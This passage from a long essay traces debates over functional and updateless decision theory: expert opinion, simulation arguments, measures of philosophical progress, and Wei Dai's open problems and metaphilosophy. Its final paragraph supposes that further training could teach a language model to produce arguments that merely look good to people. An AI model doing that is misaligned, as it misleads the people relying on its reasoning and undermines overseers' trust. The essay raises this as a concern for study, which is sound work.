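dollars. If d rises gradually, the advice changes when d reaches 0.001, where the two options are equally good. If d can only be 0 or close to 1, the jump is real.

Demski seems to have a gradual notion in mind. In his example, the predictor knows only that the agent is Scottish. Perhaps the agent's reasons come from a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. If the agent reasoned differently, those 10% might too, which could slightly shift what a predictor expects of Scots. *Cheating Death in Damascus* also requires an imperfect copy of the agent to vary with the agent to some extent, but Levinstein and Soares say they have no theory of similarity between algorithms.

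The examples FDT's supporters use show why they need a general account of when a prediction depends on an agent's algorithm. In one version of the Damascus story, Death looks up the agent's name in a reliable appointment book instead of simulating the agent. FDT's supporters count the book's entry as depending on the agent's algorithm, because the entry is "Damascus" only if the algorithm outputs "Damascus". But if 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and a predictor goes by eye colour alone, they count this as a mere correlation, and a blue-eyed FDT agent takes both boxes. These verdicts are sensible, but the two cases are extremes. A predictor who relies on someone's school essays or past purchases is somewhere in between, and so far FDT's supporters have to decide such cases by judgement.

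### The dispute over expert opinion in 2026

The LessWrong debate that produced the arguments about calculators and twins in coloured rooms began in June 2026 with *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a post by the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026). Bentham's Bulldog wrote that no academic decision theorists accept FDT. An earlier version of the post had counted one, Levinstein, but Bentham's Bulldog corrected it after learning that Levinstein does not accept the theory either.

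He argued that FDT's supporters need to explain why many laypeople and beginning students like the idea behind it while nearly all the experts who consider it at length reject it, a pattern that is usually a bad sign for a view. One commenter replied that the count was misleading because it included only people who publish in academic journals. The commenter said that many of the most accomplished philosophers now do some of their work at AI companies or at research organizations outside universities, and that a significant number of them accept some form of FDT.

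Both claims could be true, since they concern different groups, but neither comes from a survey. "Zero" is one well-informed blogger's impression, and the commenter gave no names or numbers. The correction about Levinstein shows that a philosopher who carefully defends a theory in a leading journal may no longer believe it, if he ever did. Publication is evidence that editors and referees thought the argument deserved attention, but it is little evidence of how many people the argument convinced.

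Bentham's Bulldog also gave a case that tests whether people who sympathize with FDT in the hitchhiker problem would accept it in a similar one. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time simulates each person and wakes only those who would, thirty years later, painfully cut off their own leg for no further benefit. Under FDT, someone who has been awake for thirty years should cut off the leg. The structure matches Parfit's hitchhiker, with waking in place of the rescue and the leg in place of the $1,000. Anyone who would pay the driver but keep the leg needs a reason for paying other than FDT. Gratitude or a promise might be enough, in which case the hitchhiker problem supports FDT less than it first appears to. A supporter of FDT can answer that the sacrifice is much greater here, and that a person who valued waking up enough would still want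 to be someone who makes it.

Two months later the statistician Radford Neal defended CDT in a new way. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) asks how anyone could actually run Newcomb's experiment. EDT and CDT disagree even about a weak predictor, which could work by finding statistical patterns in people's age, grades, birthplace and perhaps the results of a physical examination. After someone had filled the boxes, participants would have pen, paper and plenty of time to think over their choice. Neal argues that once we picture the experiment concretely, it is clear that they should take both boxes.

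Neal thinks that nearly perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts. If consciousness depends only on how a mind functions, the simulation would be conscious too, and a participant couldn't tell whether they were the real person or the simulation. If a simulated participant takes one box, that choice *causes* the predictor to fill it, so CDT itself recommends one-boxing. With even odds of being either, one-boxing brings the real participant an expected $500,000 through the simulation and costs them an expected $500. If the simulation is unreliable and the predictor runs it several times, choosing at random may be best.

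Neal's CDT therefore gives FDT's answers both for a predictor who relies on statistics and for one who simulates the agent, without supposing that any computation has an output other than its actual one. The argument about simulation works only if the simulated participant wants the real one to get the money, which is the assumption that separated Dai's two readings of Bomb. The argument also doesn't cover twins who never simulate each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, Neal says the correct decision is to defect, which is analogous to taking both boxes.

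### Why the theories have few academic supporters

Schwarz, who refereed the 2017 paper, blamed its rejection on poor presentation. But poor presentation can't explain much about the later response, since FDT gained few supporters even after Levinstein and Soares presented it well enough for a leading journal.

Vagueness is a better explanation, though greater precision would probably not have won many people over. MacAskill and Schwarz both complained that FDT was vague, and its defenders agree that they have no general account of counterpossibles. Demski told MacAskill that FDT was partly meant as an umbrella term for a family of theories, so some of the vagueness was deliberate. He suggested that critics look at UDT instead, which is exact for any problem that can be drawn as a single-player game tree. UDT gives a clear answer in Bomb once we know what the simulation sees, but on one reading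 it is the answer MacAskill finds absurd. Meacham's cohesive decision theory was also precise, and it attracted little discussion.

Some of the apparent rejection comes from disagreement about which question decision theory should answer. MacAskill and Schwarz both distinguish the question of how to design an agent from the question of which act is rational.

There is less evidence about incentives. MacAskill wrote his critique because Carl Shulman, a friend of both camps, suggested a way to explore the disagreement without spending much time on it. MacAskill warned that he probably could not answer comments, and he could name only one other academic who had discussed FDT publicly. University philosophers earn little credit for replying to forum posts, so we cannot infer what the rest think from their silence. But incentives do not explain why those who did read the theory and respond thought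 it was wrong.

Much of the disagreement seems to rest on intuitions about cases. Schwarz called FDT's advice to the blackmail victim insane, but acknowledged that Yudkowsky and Soares would call his own advice irrational. He added, "Neither of us can prove that their judgement is right from neutral premises." The surveys suggest that both communities strengthen their members' intuitions or attract people who already share them. Among philosophy undergraduates in 2009, 40 favoured one box and 35 favoured two, while most had no settled view. On LessWrong in 2012, 726 people favoured one box and 78 favoured two. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* points out that almost every post there on the problem had argued for one-boxing or assumed it. LessWrong's near-unanimity is therefore weak evidence for one-boxing. The specialists' majority is somewhat better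 evidence for two-boxing, because they know the arguments on both sides, but their field has also selected and trained them.

The theories may have few supporters because they are mistaken. The blackmail and bomb objections depend on the premise that an agent should choose by what it now knows about its situation. That premise conflicts with UDT, but critics mostly treat it as too obvious to need an argument. The objection about counterpossibles doesn't depend on that premise. Demski said this difficulty would seem damning if another theory could avoid it, but he continued to defend the approach because he didn't believe any could.

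## Which reasoning moves recur, and what kind of progress they made

The work behind UDT and FDT may have made progress even though philosophers have a low opinion of both theories. People can learn from developing a theory that turns out to be mistaken, and reasoning moves that helped with Newcomb's problem may help elsewhere. A few of these moves recur throughout the five episodes. Most episodes used several, and the table lists the one or two that contributed most to each.

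| Episode | Main move | What prompted it | How anyone could check it | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking which agent to build | Ask which procedure to build, instead of which act is rational | The prospect of machines that rewrite themselves | Calculate how each kind of agent fares and whether it would keep its own procedure | Which problems are fair tests, and which moment's beliefs to judge a design by |
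| Choosing without updating | Describe the agent as a program, and choose a policy instead of an act | Many puzzles about copies, forgetting and predictors | Write a puzzle as a short program and work out what the agent gets | Where the prior comes from, and what to do about indexical values |
| Proving that programs can cooperate | Prove theorems about very simple agents | Dai's undefined "mathematical intuition" | Check the proof, by hand or by computer | Bargaining, and agents that can't read each other |
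| Supposing a different output | Put a labelled placeholder where a part of the theory is missing | The wish for one formula that covers both Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion | Compare verdicts, but only where everyone would draw the same graph | How to draw the graph |
| Commitment races | Look for cases that break one's own theory | Predictors with aims of their own | Work out the payoffs when several such agents meet | Who gives way, and what an agent should ignore |

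### Results that have lasted

The theorems are the most secure results, because they hold whatever philosophers conclude about rationality. But each theorem applies only to agents that satisfy its assumptions.

Searching for cases that break one's own theory has also produced lasting results, mostly negative ones. After Dai described the two numbered copies, nobody could go back to choosing outputs one input at a time, so the move from acts to policies has lasted too. The five-and-ten problem ruled out the simplest kind of proof search, and Troll Bridge exposed a flaw in the repaired version. Counterexamples to the older theories rarely had this effect. Supporters of EDT answered the smoking lesion with the tickle defence, and supporters of CDT answered the taunt about riches by denying that rational people can always expect to be rich. Dai's algorithm was much harder to defend in this way,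 because it failed on either assumption about how the copies' outputs were connected.

Describing the agent as a computation therefore helped mainly by making other reasoning moves possible. It gave readers definite verdicts that they could check and find wrong.

Supporters of the theories found many of these faults themselves, often in public and sometimes within days. By contrast, *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) describes how many academic philosophers spend years trying to publish papers on narrow questions that very few people read. Quick criticism probably helped the newcomers, but others practiced it too, as the economists' replies about the absent-minded driver show.

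### Difficulties that moved elsewhere

Other moves replaced one difficulty with another. *On Functional Decision Theory* traces the case for FDT to the idea that we should judge how rational a pattern of behaviour is by how good it is for the agent. A designer can work out how well an agent does, so asking which agent to design brought quick agreement about Parfit's hitchhiker. The old dispute then returned over whether to judge a design by beliefs from before or after the prediction.

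UDT's treatment of Sleeping Beauty and similar puzzles is a clearer case, because it turns a question about probability into one about what an agent cares about. In the comments under *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai said that this might even make the puzzles harder to solve, because "we don't have a great track record of solving ethical problems". Moving a difficulty is useful if people have better tools for its new form. Armstrong's calculations show that this holds for part of the problem, since anyone can work out which bets follow from which preferences, but the calculations don't help an agent choose its preferences.

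Placeholders have a mixed record. Dai's "mathematical intuition" gave other people a well-defined part to work on, but it turned out to contain at least two problems. Logical induction went a long way towards solving one of them, how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical facts. The other, how to suppose that a computation returns something it doesn't, is still unsolved. FDT's graph is a placeholder for the same missing part. It made the theory easier to state but didn't supply that part.

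Dai's habit of collecting puzzles and looking for a common cause is harder to judge. He began *Towards a New Decision Theory* by treating the known paradoxes as signs of deficiencies in existing theories. Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma come last in his *List of Problems That Motivated UDT*, after entries that ask how to make decisions if all possible worlds exist, how to design an agent that cares about the outside world and not just its sensory inputs, and what a decision is. Dai recalled that before UDT he had toyed with the idea that nobody can change the quantum state of the universe, and that deciding means choosing which branch of it one's consciousness continues into. Someone with only one puzzle to solve might have settled for that, because it is easier to accept an answer made to fit one puzzle when there isn't a long list of others to solve.

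The risk is that the puzzles have no common cause. One reader of the list thought that copies posed no problem. The reader argued that an engineer who wires two robot arms to one controller uses a single variable for both, and can treat two identical controllers the same way. In the reader's view, philosophers were getting stuck on "some random minor implementation detail". Dai replied by asking whether the reader also considered von Neumann and Morgenstern's work on decision theory, or Aristotle's first steps towards formal logic, irrelevant. The engineer's solution is close to Dai's, since it uses one variable for every place where the same computation runs. It works for identical controllers but doesn't help with controllers that are merely similar, a case that UDT and FDT also have trouble with.

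### Agreement as a measure of progress

Whether this is progress depends on what counts as philosophical progress. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), David Chalmers measures it by *collective convergence to the truth*, which happens when more philosophers come to agree on the correct answer to a question. Chalmers argues that philosophers have converged much less on their big questions than mathematicians and natural scientists have on theirs. When he wrote, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems that David Hilbert set in 1900 and had partly solved seven more. Philosophers had reached far less agreement on the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912).

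Newcomb's problem was among the least settled of the 30 questions in the 2009 survey. On seven of the questions, more than 60% of respondents supported the same answer. On Newcomb's problem, 47% chose neither one box nor two.

The work on UDT shows little progress by this measure. Decision theorists with a definite view on Newcomb's problem moved slightly towards two-boxing between 2009 and 2020, while LessWrong's readers overwhelmingly favoured one-boxing. Either the specialists moved away from the correct answer or most of LessWrong's readers agreed on the wrong one.

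Chalmers blames the lack of agreement on premises that opponents can deny without giving up much. One example is the argument that FDT agents end up richer and therefore choose better, since a two-boxer can deny that getting richer shows that someone chose well. Chalmers says that arguments of this kind typically lead to "sophisticated disagreement", in which each side learns what else it must accept to keep its view. MacAskill's global CDT fits this description, as does Neal's argument that CDT recommends one box to someone who might be a simulation. MacAskill and Neal both keep CDT while accommodating much of what its critics wanted.

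Chalmers also observes that philosophers agree more easily on negative and conditional claims. The best-supported results of the five episodes are mostly of this type. For example, if a CDT agent can edit its code before a predictor reads it, it will stop following CDT. Chalmers accepts many kinds of progress, including new views, better arguments and a better grasp of the issues, so he could count most of this work as progress, even though it has not brought agreement on which act is rational.

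### Problems that people have solved

In *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, Stoljar is more optimistic because he looks at problems as people originally stated them. Many are what he calls *boundary problems*, which consist of three claims that can't all be true. The first sets a limit on what can be true or reasonable, the second is that something would exceed that limit if it existed, and the third is that it does exist. People solve the problem by rejecting or changing one of the claims, usually the first.

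Stoljar's main example is Descartes's problem about mind and body. Descartes identified matter with extension in space, and argued that thought couldn't consist of extension alone. Later scientists and philosophers decided that matter is what *fills* space, so Descartes's argument against materialism failed. Philosophers still argue about consciousness, but Stoljar considers that a different problem, a successor to Descartes's.

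We can put the dispute about copies in this form:

- Only what an act causes can make it rational.
- Leaving the $1,000 in Lewis's game between copies causes nothing good for the player who leaves it.
- Leaving the $1,000 is rational.

Supporters of UDT reject the first claim, and supporters of CDT reject the third. In Stoljar's examples, nearly everybody eventually gave up the same claim. That hasn't happened here, so the problem doesn't look solved by his standard.

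The theorem about FairBots solved a narrower problem by refuting the common assumption that two programs can't cooperate if each is waiting for proof that the other will. The solution raised new problems about bargaining and about programs that can see only part of each other's code, but Stoljar thinks new problems don't cancel a solution. If a historian shows that the First World War caused the Second, people can then ask what caused the First, but the historian has still made progress.

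Stoljar also counts better explanations as progress. He borrows his criteria from David Lewis, who held that good explanatory information is, among other things, correct, new, justified and not so abstract that it leaves too many possibilities open. According to FDT, two copies act alike because both acts depend on one function. This explanation was new to most decision theorists and addresses what puzzled them, but it leaves too much open about which other systems depend on that function.

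### Truth, knowledge and understanding

Dellsén, Lawler and Norton argue in *Thinking about Progress* that optimists and pessimists about philosophical progress talk past each other because they rarely say what such progress would be. The paper adapts four accounts of scientific progress to philosophy. These accounts give different verdicts on UDT and FDT.

| Account | When philosophy makes progress | Verdict on UDT and FDT |
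|---|---|---|
| Truthlikeness | Philosophers come to accept theories that capture more of the whole truth, even if those theories are strictly false | Depends on whether the truth about rational choice is closer to UDT or to CDT |
| Problem-solving | A research tradition's unsolved problems become fewer or less important | A step backwards if we simply count the open problems |
| Epistemic | Philosophers know more | Progress on theorems and failed algorithms, but not on which act is rational |
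| Noetic | Philosophers understand more, so they can explain and predict better | Progress on how programs, copies and predictors interact |

The problem-solving account, which comes from the philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Larry Laudan, has the odd consequence that a tradition can make progress by deciding that a question no longer matters. Many supporters of UDT stopped asking how probable heads is when Beauty wakes up, and could therefore count the puzzle as dealt with. Slepnev still considered the question important, and by his standards they had only avoided it. Dellsén and his co-authors note that, on this account, whether a tradition has made progress depends on who decides which problems count.

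Widespread disagreement matters most on the epistemic account, because many philosophers think people can't know something if equally well-informed people reject it. On the other three accounts, disagreement doesn't by itself rule out progress.

In *What Is Philosophical Progress?*, Dellsén develops the fourth account further with a slightly different group, including Firing. They say that philosophy makes progress when it puts people in a position to increase their understanding. To understand something better is to have a more accurate or more complete picture of what it depends on and what depends on it. Progress doesn't require people to know that the picture is right, or even to have looked at it yet, as long as someone has made it publicly available.

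Dellsén and his co-authors support this with a story about Dr N., a scientist who publishes a discovery in a little-read journal. Everyone who read the paper dies or forgets it. Years later, another scientist finds it in an index and builds on it. They find it implausible that science regressed in the meantime. Meacham's cohesive decision theory is a similar case, because Dai came across the paper and forgot it. On this account, Meacham made progress when he published, whether or not anyone noticed.

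The account also affects when the newcomers made their progress. Issa Rice, who wrote the first version of a *Timeline of decision theory*, records that Dai proposed UDT2, a further version of UDT, on a private mailing list in 2011. Slepnev described the idea publicly in September 2013. For those two years, only members of the list could use it. Yudkowsky had also kept his main idea to himself for a time. Such private work can *promote* progress by leading to something public, but it doesn't yet *constitute* progress for the field.

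Dellsén and his co-authors think a new counterexample or distinction can itself be progress. Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that someone can have a justified true belief without having knowledge. He didn't say what knowledge is, but he corrected a common picture of what it depends on. The example of the numbered copies did the same for UDT1, and counterfactual mugging separated the effects of being predicted from the effects of updating. It is less clear whether FDT's central idea is progress. Yudkowsky and Soares added new dependence relations to the existing picture, and whether that improved it depends on whether those relations are real, which MacAskill doubted.

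On the philosopher Helen Beebee's more generous view, philosophers make progress by finding sets of views that hold together under examination, whether or not they are true. By that standard the episodes were very productive, since UDT, global CDT and commitment theory are all positions that someone could hold. Dellsén and his co-authors reject Beebee's view because it would allow philosophy to make progress even if everyone's theories were becoming less accurate.

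### Seven open problems

Dai's own verdict in 2023 was that UDT had made decision theory more puzzling. Where there had been one major open problem, the dispute between CDT and EDT, there were now many. He listed seven, adding that he might have forgotten some:

1. Indexical values are not reflectively consistent, but people seem to have them.
2. Commitment races extend into logical time, and the obvious way to make an agent logically updateless may not work.
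3. If different approaches to anthropic reasoning are really different preferences, where do those preferences come from?
4. In 2TDT-1CDT, the few CDT agents do better than the majority.
5. Game theory is more confusing under UDT than anything CDT agents have to deal with.
6. UDT assumes that agents can read their own source code and inputs. People can't, so how should they reason about logical connections between their choices and other people's?
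7. How should we define conditionals about what a computation returns, and would agents that used the definitions choose sensibly?

Dai wrote that he was "really not sure" whether UDT was on the right track. He suggested that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had perhaps made a mistake by presenting FDT as a clear advance, and that academic philosophers might have been more interested in a set of deep new puzzles.

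He soon decided this was unfair, because MIRI had sent him drafts of its papers and he didn't think he had objected. In the early days, UDT had looked like a clear advance. It seemed to solve several problems at once, and nobody knew the remaining ones would stay open for so long.

A different presentation probably also wouldn't have won over philosophers who objected to what FDT recommends. When Sylvester Kollin read the seven problems, he didn't understand some, thought others were misguided, and believed the rest had obvious answers, though that made him suspect he was missing something.

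Others were more positive. One reader called UDT a clear advance because its intuition was more satisfying than CDT or EDT, even without a full formal theory. Vanessa Kosoy thought that later work on learning agents had strengthened the case for UDT's main intuition, though not for any of the early attempts to formalize it. She also thought 2TDT-1CDT set too high a standard for a decision theory. She argued that in Chicken, any sensible theory swerves when it faces a rock, which can't swerve. If an ideal theory always led to one definite outcome, two agents using it would have to split the gains evenly, so the rock would do better against such an agent than the agent would do against its own copy. Dai replied that nobody can adopt a rock as a decision theory, but a CDT agent can consider becoming a UDT agent and have good reason not to.

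As Kosoy worked out her answer, she found mistakes in what she had already posted. She had claimed that her agents always reach outcomes in which no one could do better without someone else doing worse. She then realized that if the agents are different enough, all three players in 2TDT-1CDT might defect. Dai said this matched his experience of philosophy, in which an approach can seem very close to a final solution until new problems appear.

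### Is finding problems progress?

Dai's verdict suggests failure only if progress means having fewer problems. Justin Weinberg has suggested that philosophical progress consists mainly of creating questions. Dellsén and colleagues discuss this view, but they think new questions may only promote progress, by leading someone to an answer, rather than being progress themselves.

Weinberg's view needs qualifying, because a confused theory can generate endless questions. Supporters of discarded scientific theories also had plenty of problems to work on, and many of those problems vanished with the theories. We can therefore ask which of Dai's seven problems would survive if everyone abandoned UDT.

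At least three of the seven problems would still be problems if UDT were mistaken. An egoist about to step into a copying machine has inconsistent values under any theory. Commitment races threaten all agents that can predict each other and bind themselves. Gauthier's constrained maximizers lose to hidden defectors for much the same reason as the UDT agents in 2TDT-1CDT. The other four problems, such as how to do game theory with UDT, depend more heavily on UDT or something like it being right.

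The problems also differ in how easily someone could recognize a solution. 2TDT-1CDT comes with payoffs, so anyone can test a proposed answer. "Game theory is more confusing" is closer to a complaint, so it is harder to say what would resolve it. One reader thought the sixth problem had a familiar answer, since people who can't read each other's source code already urge each other to vote on the grounds that democracy would fail if nobody did. But a voter can't learn from this argument how many other people are reasoning the same way.

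Some of the problems have also led to further work. Martín Soto commented on Dai's post that he and Demski had run into several of them while trying to formalize logical updatelessness. So the strongest case for progress rests on the problems that are precise and would outlast the theory, and Dai's total of seven is a poor measure of progress.

### Did the work stall in 2012?

Rice's timeline labels the years up to 2006 "the bad old days", lists Drescher's book, TDT and UDT under 2006 to 2010, and labels 2010 to 2012 "more progress" and 2012 onwards "stagnation?". The detailed list seems to support the suggestion of stagnation. It has seven entries for 2009 and 2010 but only six for the next eight years, and two of those six announce new websites.

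Part of the gap is in the timeline, which has no entries for 2013 or 2016, though the workshop that produced FairBot took place in April 2013, and logical induction and Critch's theorem about limited proof searches both date from 2016. Rice notes that the five-and-ten problem and the attempts to use logical inductors in decision theory are still missing. The entries end in 2018, before Troll Bridge, commitment races and most of the work on open-minded updatelessness and safe Pareto improvements. In 2026 Duclaux and colleagues checked a version of Löbian cooperation by computer, and Demski published his account of calibrated problems.

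New theories became rarer. Dai and Yudkowsky proposed TDT, UDT1 and UDT1.1 within about a year, and FDT mostly restated ideas from that time more clearly. Later contributors have mainly proved theorems, found flaws and studied how several agents interact, so it was reasonable to pose "stagnation" as a question rather than assert it.

Progress may have slowed for reasons other than the approach running out of ideas. Dai mostly stopped working on decision theory and turned to metaphilosophy, and one person's choice matters in a field this small. The first puzzles may also have been the easiest, since much of what Dai combined in 2009 was already in other people's comments.

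### One case, told mostly by its participants

This is a single case, and people know about it because it produced something. Other groups may have used the same moves, got nowhere, and remained little known. Academic philosophers and economists also made some of these moves without producing UDT. The moves therefore don't guarantee a result, and one case can't show how much each contributed.

Most of the testimony comes from participants looking back. The timeline lists a 2006 email by Dai because he later called it "proto-UDT", and a 2002 message by Hal Finney because Dai later thought it came close to TDT. Building a history this way selects for messages whose ideas were later developed. The same mailing lists presumably contain many other ideas that seemed just as promising at the time.

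Dai's account of his motives also suggests that the design question was not the only starting point. The earliest post he links to in his list of problems is from 1997, when he had no interest in AI and was wondering how people would use probabilities once minds could be copied. He probably found the design question useful because he already had puzzles to apply it to.

The dated posts are better evidence than these recollections because they preserve mistakes their authors hadn't yet noticed, such as Dai's belief that UDT1 would find the best overall strategy. But the posts are incomplete. In April 2010, Gary Drescher proposed a problem called "agent simulates predictor" on the private mailing list. In this problem, an agent has enough computing power to work out what its predictor will do. Slepnev made the problem public 13 months later, and the public record doesn't show what members of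 the list tried in between.

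## What the case suggests about formalizing philosophical method

Dai left decision theory much as he had come to it, by asking where his current subject came from. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he says that he became interested in the philosophy of science at 15. At 20 he turned to probability theory, because Bayesian reasoning seemed to explain why science works, and at 25 to decision theory, hoping it would explain probability. At 35 he asked where decision theory comes from. It seemed to come from philosophers doing philosophy, so he began to ask what doing philosophy consists of.

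He also had a practical reason. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), he wrote that making a safe AI seemed to require people, within decades, either to solve most of the outstanding problems of philosophy themselves or to work out what philosophy is and how to program an AI to do it. He wasn't optimistic about either, but thought the second was slightly easier, or at least less explored.

Dai uses "philosophy" to mean work on confusing problems for which people lack serviceable, explicitly understood methods, so a problem leaves philosophy once someone finds such a method. For example, the question of whether two programs can cooperate when each waits for proof about the other became mathematics as soon as someone stated it in Peano arithmetic. Dai suggests in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) that philosophy may be a fully general but painfully slow way to solve problems. People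 therefore do better to use it to find faster methods, as when they used it to develop logic instead of settling mathematical questions one by one. He would like people to understand philosophy at least as well as they now understand mathematics and science.

### Could an updating agent come to doubt updating?

*Metaphilosophical Mysteries* begins with the history of Dai's own field. People once had no concept of probability. They learned to calculate gambling odds, developed expected utility theory and Bayesian updating, and then began to suspect that these were wrong or incomplete. Dai asked whether an agent built to follow these theories could ever have come to suspect the same thing, and he thought it couldn't.

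His imagined agent updates on a *universal prior*, which assigns probabilities before any evidence comes in. The prior covers every computer program that could be generating the agent's observations, and it favours short programs. The probability that the observations begin with a sequence x is

P(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, and the length is in bits. A program that is ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times as much weight.

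Suppose the agent finds a black box that is really a halting oracle, able to tell whether any program will ever stop. No computer program can do this, so a prior that covers only worlds a program could generate gives the oracle a probability of zero. Bayes's rule then says:

P(oracle | evidence) = P(oracle) × P(evidence | oracle) / P(evidence)

This is zero whatever the evidence, so the agent never believes the box is an oracle, however many hard questions the box answers correctly. A person would probably be convinced fairly soon.

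Some readers replied that evidence quickly outweighs any prior, which is true of small probabilities but not of zero. Yudkowsky had a better objection. The universal prior assigns probabilities to sequences of observations, not to kinds of universe. A program can presumably imitate a human brain, so one of the programs that the prior includes makes the same forecasts about the box as a person would. If those forecasts keep succeeding, the agent gives that program more weight and eventually predicts the box as well as the person does, without ever believing in oracles. A reader who had defended Dai's argument retracted a comment after learning this.

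Dai answered with a betting game on a sequence of 1s, with 0s only at enormously distant positions given by the *busy beaver* function, which grows faster than any computable function. After seeing some of the 0s, an agent with the universal prior bets on 0 at positions that a short program can find, such as twice the position of the last one, and loses. It also fails to bet on the next 0 when it comes. A person who has recognized the pattern avoids the wasted bets.

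One reader thought this unfair, because the person knows about the pattern from the start, and the agent might still do better on average over all possible worlds. Dai replied that supporters of the universal prior claim that it eventually does as well as any computable rival, even one with inside information. They can prove this for worlds that a program could generate. Yudkowsky and others had extended the claim to all worlds, and the game refutes only that extension. Dai then proposed a rule that would "surely" improve the agent in uncomputable worlds, but struck out "surely" and said he had to think more.

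Other readers asked what it means for a prior to be wrong. One pointed out that a device could pass every test possible in the universe and still not be a halting oracle, so the person's belief in the oracle might be the mistake. Dai also argued more generally that, whichever formal language a designer bases a prior on, the prior gives a probability of zero to a device that decides the truth of every sentence in that language. This is because, by a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski, such a device has no finite description in the language. A reader answered that a fault common to all such priors can't be a reason to reject any one of them.

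People may also have blind spots of this kind, which by their nature they would never notice. Dai granted this, but wondered why people seem to have fewer than one would expect of evolved creatures. He thought people might have a single general ability to philosophize. Another reader suggested that people use so many unrelated rules of thumb that the rules rarely all fail at once. Dai asked what then determines which rule is right, and nobody had a good answer.

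The oracle is a problem for the agent's prior. Whether the agent could come to doubt *updating* is a separate question, which the work on self-modifying agents answers more exactly than the 2010 discussion did. An updating agent that can edit its code, and thinks it may face counterfactual mugging, will arrange in advance to pay Omega. It will stop updating in such cases without concluding that updating was a mistake. But if it first hears of the game after the coin has landed, it will refuse, and its procedure gives it no reason to reconsider. Many of Nesov's readers, who were in that position, did reconsider.

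They may have been wrong to do so. One reader of Dai's post insisted that updating is always right and that the only question is how to approximate it. But Dai's argument can still work with a weaker premise, that a competent reasoner must be able to ask whether its own standard of reasoning is correct. An agent that evaluates everything by one fixed standard can't seriously ask this. The argument applies less directly to today's language models, which learn from human writing and can repeat the case against updating because people have already made it.

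### Which steps could someone write down?

Some of the reasoning that led to UDT and FDT is already formal. A computer can check the proof that two FairBots cooperate, and it can work out what a given algorithm earns in a small world program. In 2026, Duclaux and colleagues published a Lean formalization for FairBots with limited searches, and AI agents wrote most of it. Lean checks every step, so once people agree on what a theorem states, they don't have to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof.

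*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* explains that a proof can end a mathematical debate, while a philosophical debate might continue through any number of arguments and replies. Dai compares philosophy to a machine that can revise its answer without limit. Even if the machine eventually settles on the right answer, an observer never knows whether the current answer is the final one.

Finding counterexamples can be partly formalized. In the example that exposed the fault in UDT1, two numbered copies each return A or B, so there are four combinations of outputs. If each combination pays either $10 or nothing, there are only 16 possible games. A program could go through them all, comparing what an algorithm earns with what the best policy earns, and would find the game in which the copies must choose differently. But the search needs a completely specified algorithm, and Dai's specification left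 out the "mathematical intuition". Someone must also decide beforehand that an algorithm should earn as much as the best policy.

That decision was uncontroversial for the numbered copies but not for the bomb. A program could easily find MacAskill's case and calculate that the policy of taking the bomb has the highest expected utility, but it couldn't determine whether the policy or our reaction to it is at fault.

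Another common move was to separate things that people had treated as one. Nesov's coin example separated being predicted from updating, and later work split Dai's "mathematical intuition" into beliefs about unproved facts and suppositions about a computation's output. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* proposes to formalize philosophical reasoning as whatever mental algorithms find valid ways to divide a subject into higher-level concepts. The idea fits these examples, because each division let people work on one part at a time. Deciding which divisions are valid is harder. MacAskill separated the question of what to do from the question of which agent to build, but Demski thought this division hid a conflict within a single subject.

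They disagree about whether someone has posed the wrong question, and no agreed test settled any dispute of this kind. We could check mechanically that Dai's treatment of Sleeping Beauty gives an answer for every bet, but not whether Slepnev was right that it leaves out something important.

People also had no agreed way to tell when an intuition should give way to a theory. A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* who works on the theory of learning agents offered an informal standard, under which an answer is good if, after enough reflection, it seems intuitive, logically consistent and parsimonious. Someone replied that intuitions differ, which is one reason philosophers fail to agree. The standard also lacks a rule for weighing these criteria against each other. FDT's supporters can claim that a single rule covering both Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion is parsimonious,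 and MacAskill can reply that its advice about the bomb is intolerable.

DTBench, a benchmark for AI models, separates questions in much the same way. The research group Epoch AI reports accuracy on the 407 questions that test skill in decision theory. A second expert checked each answer, and random guessing would score 40%. DTBench also includes questions about attitudes, such as whether the model recommends one-boxing, but Epoch AI leaves these out of the score because they have no objectively correct answers. A model could therefore get a perfect score without showing any ability to settle the dispute that started the field.

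All these steps concern evaluating ideas, but someone also has to come up with them. In 2019 Dai divided philosophical reasoning into three parts: proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and changing a hidden mental state that affects the other two. He thought machine learning might capture evaluation. Proposals are harder because there are few examples to learn from, and the mental state is harder still because nobody can observe it. The posts about UDT fit this description, since they record what people proposed and how others criticized it but seldom explain why an idea occurred to someone.

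Another commenter on the 2023 post thought this part less mysterious, saying that people learn rules of thumb in areas where they get feedback, then try them on more abstract questions. The commenter's example was the "Dutch book", a set of bets sure to lose money, which passed from sports betting into theories of rational belief. Dai didn't recognize his own experience in this. The only such rule he could think of was that computer science is cool and might be worth applying to philosophical problems. He thought a rule that coarse could neither explain detailed reasoning nor help anyone build an AI that does philosophy well.

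### Do AI systems need a theory of philosophy?

Dai worries that AI systems will become good at science and technology before they become good at philosophy. In his 2023 comments, he described several ways this could happen. A language model might learn to philosophize well from its training texts, but its users might not know how to bring that ability out. Further training might then teach it to produce arguments that merely look good to people. Developers might also discover the weakness only after spending too much money on the model to hold it back. In June 2026, the research organization Forethought interviewed Dai about whether AI's lag in philosophy is inevitable.

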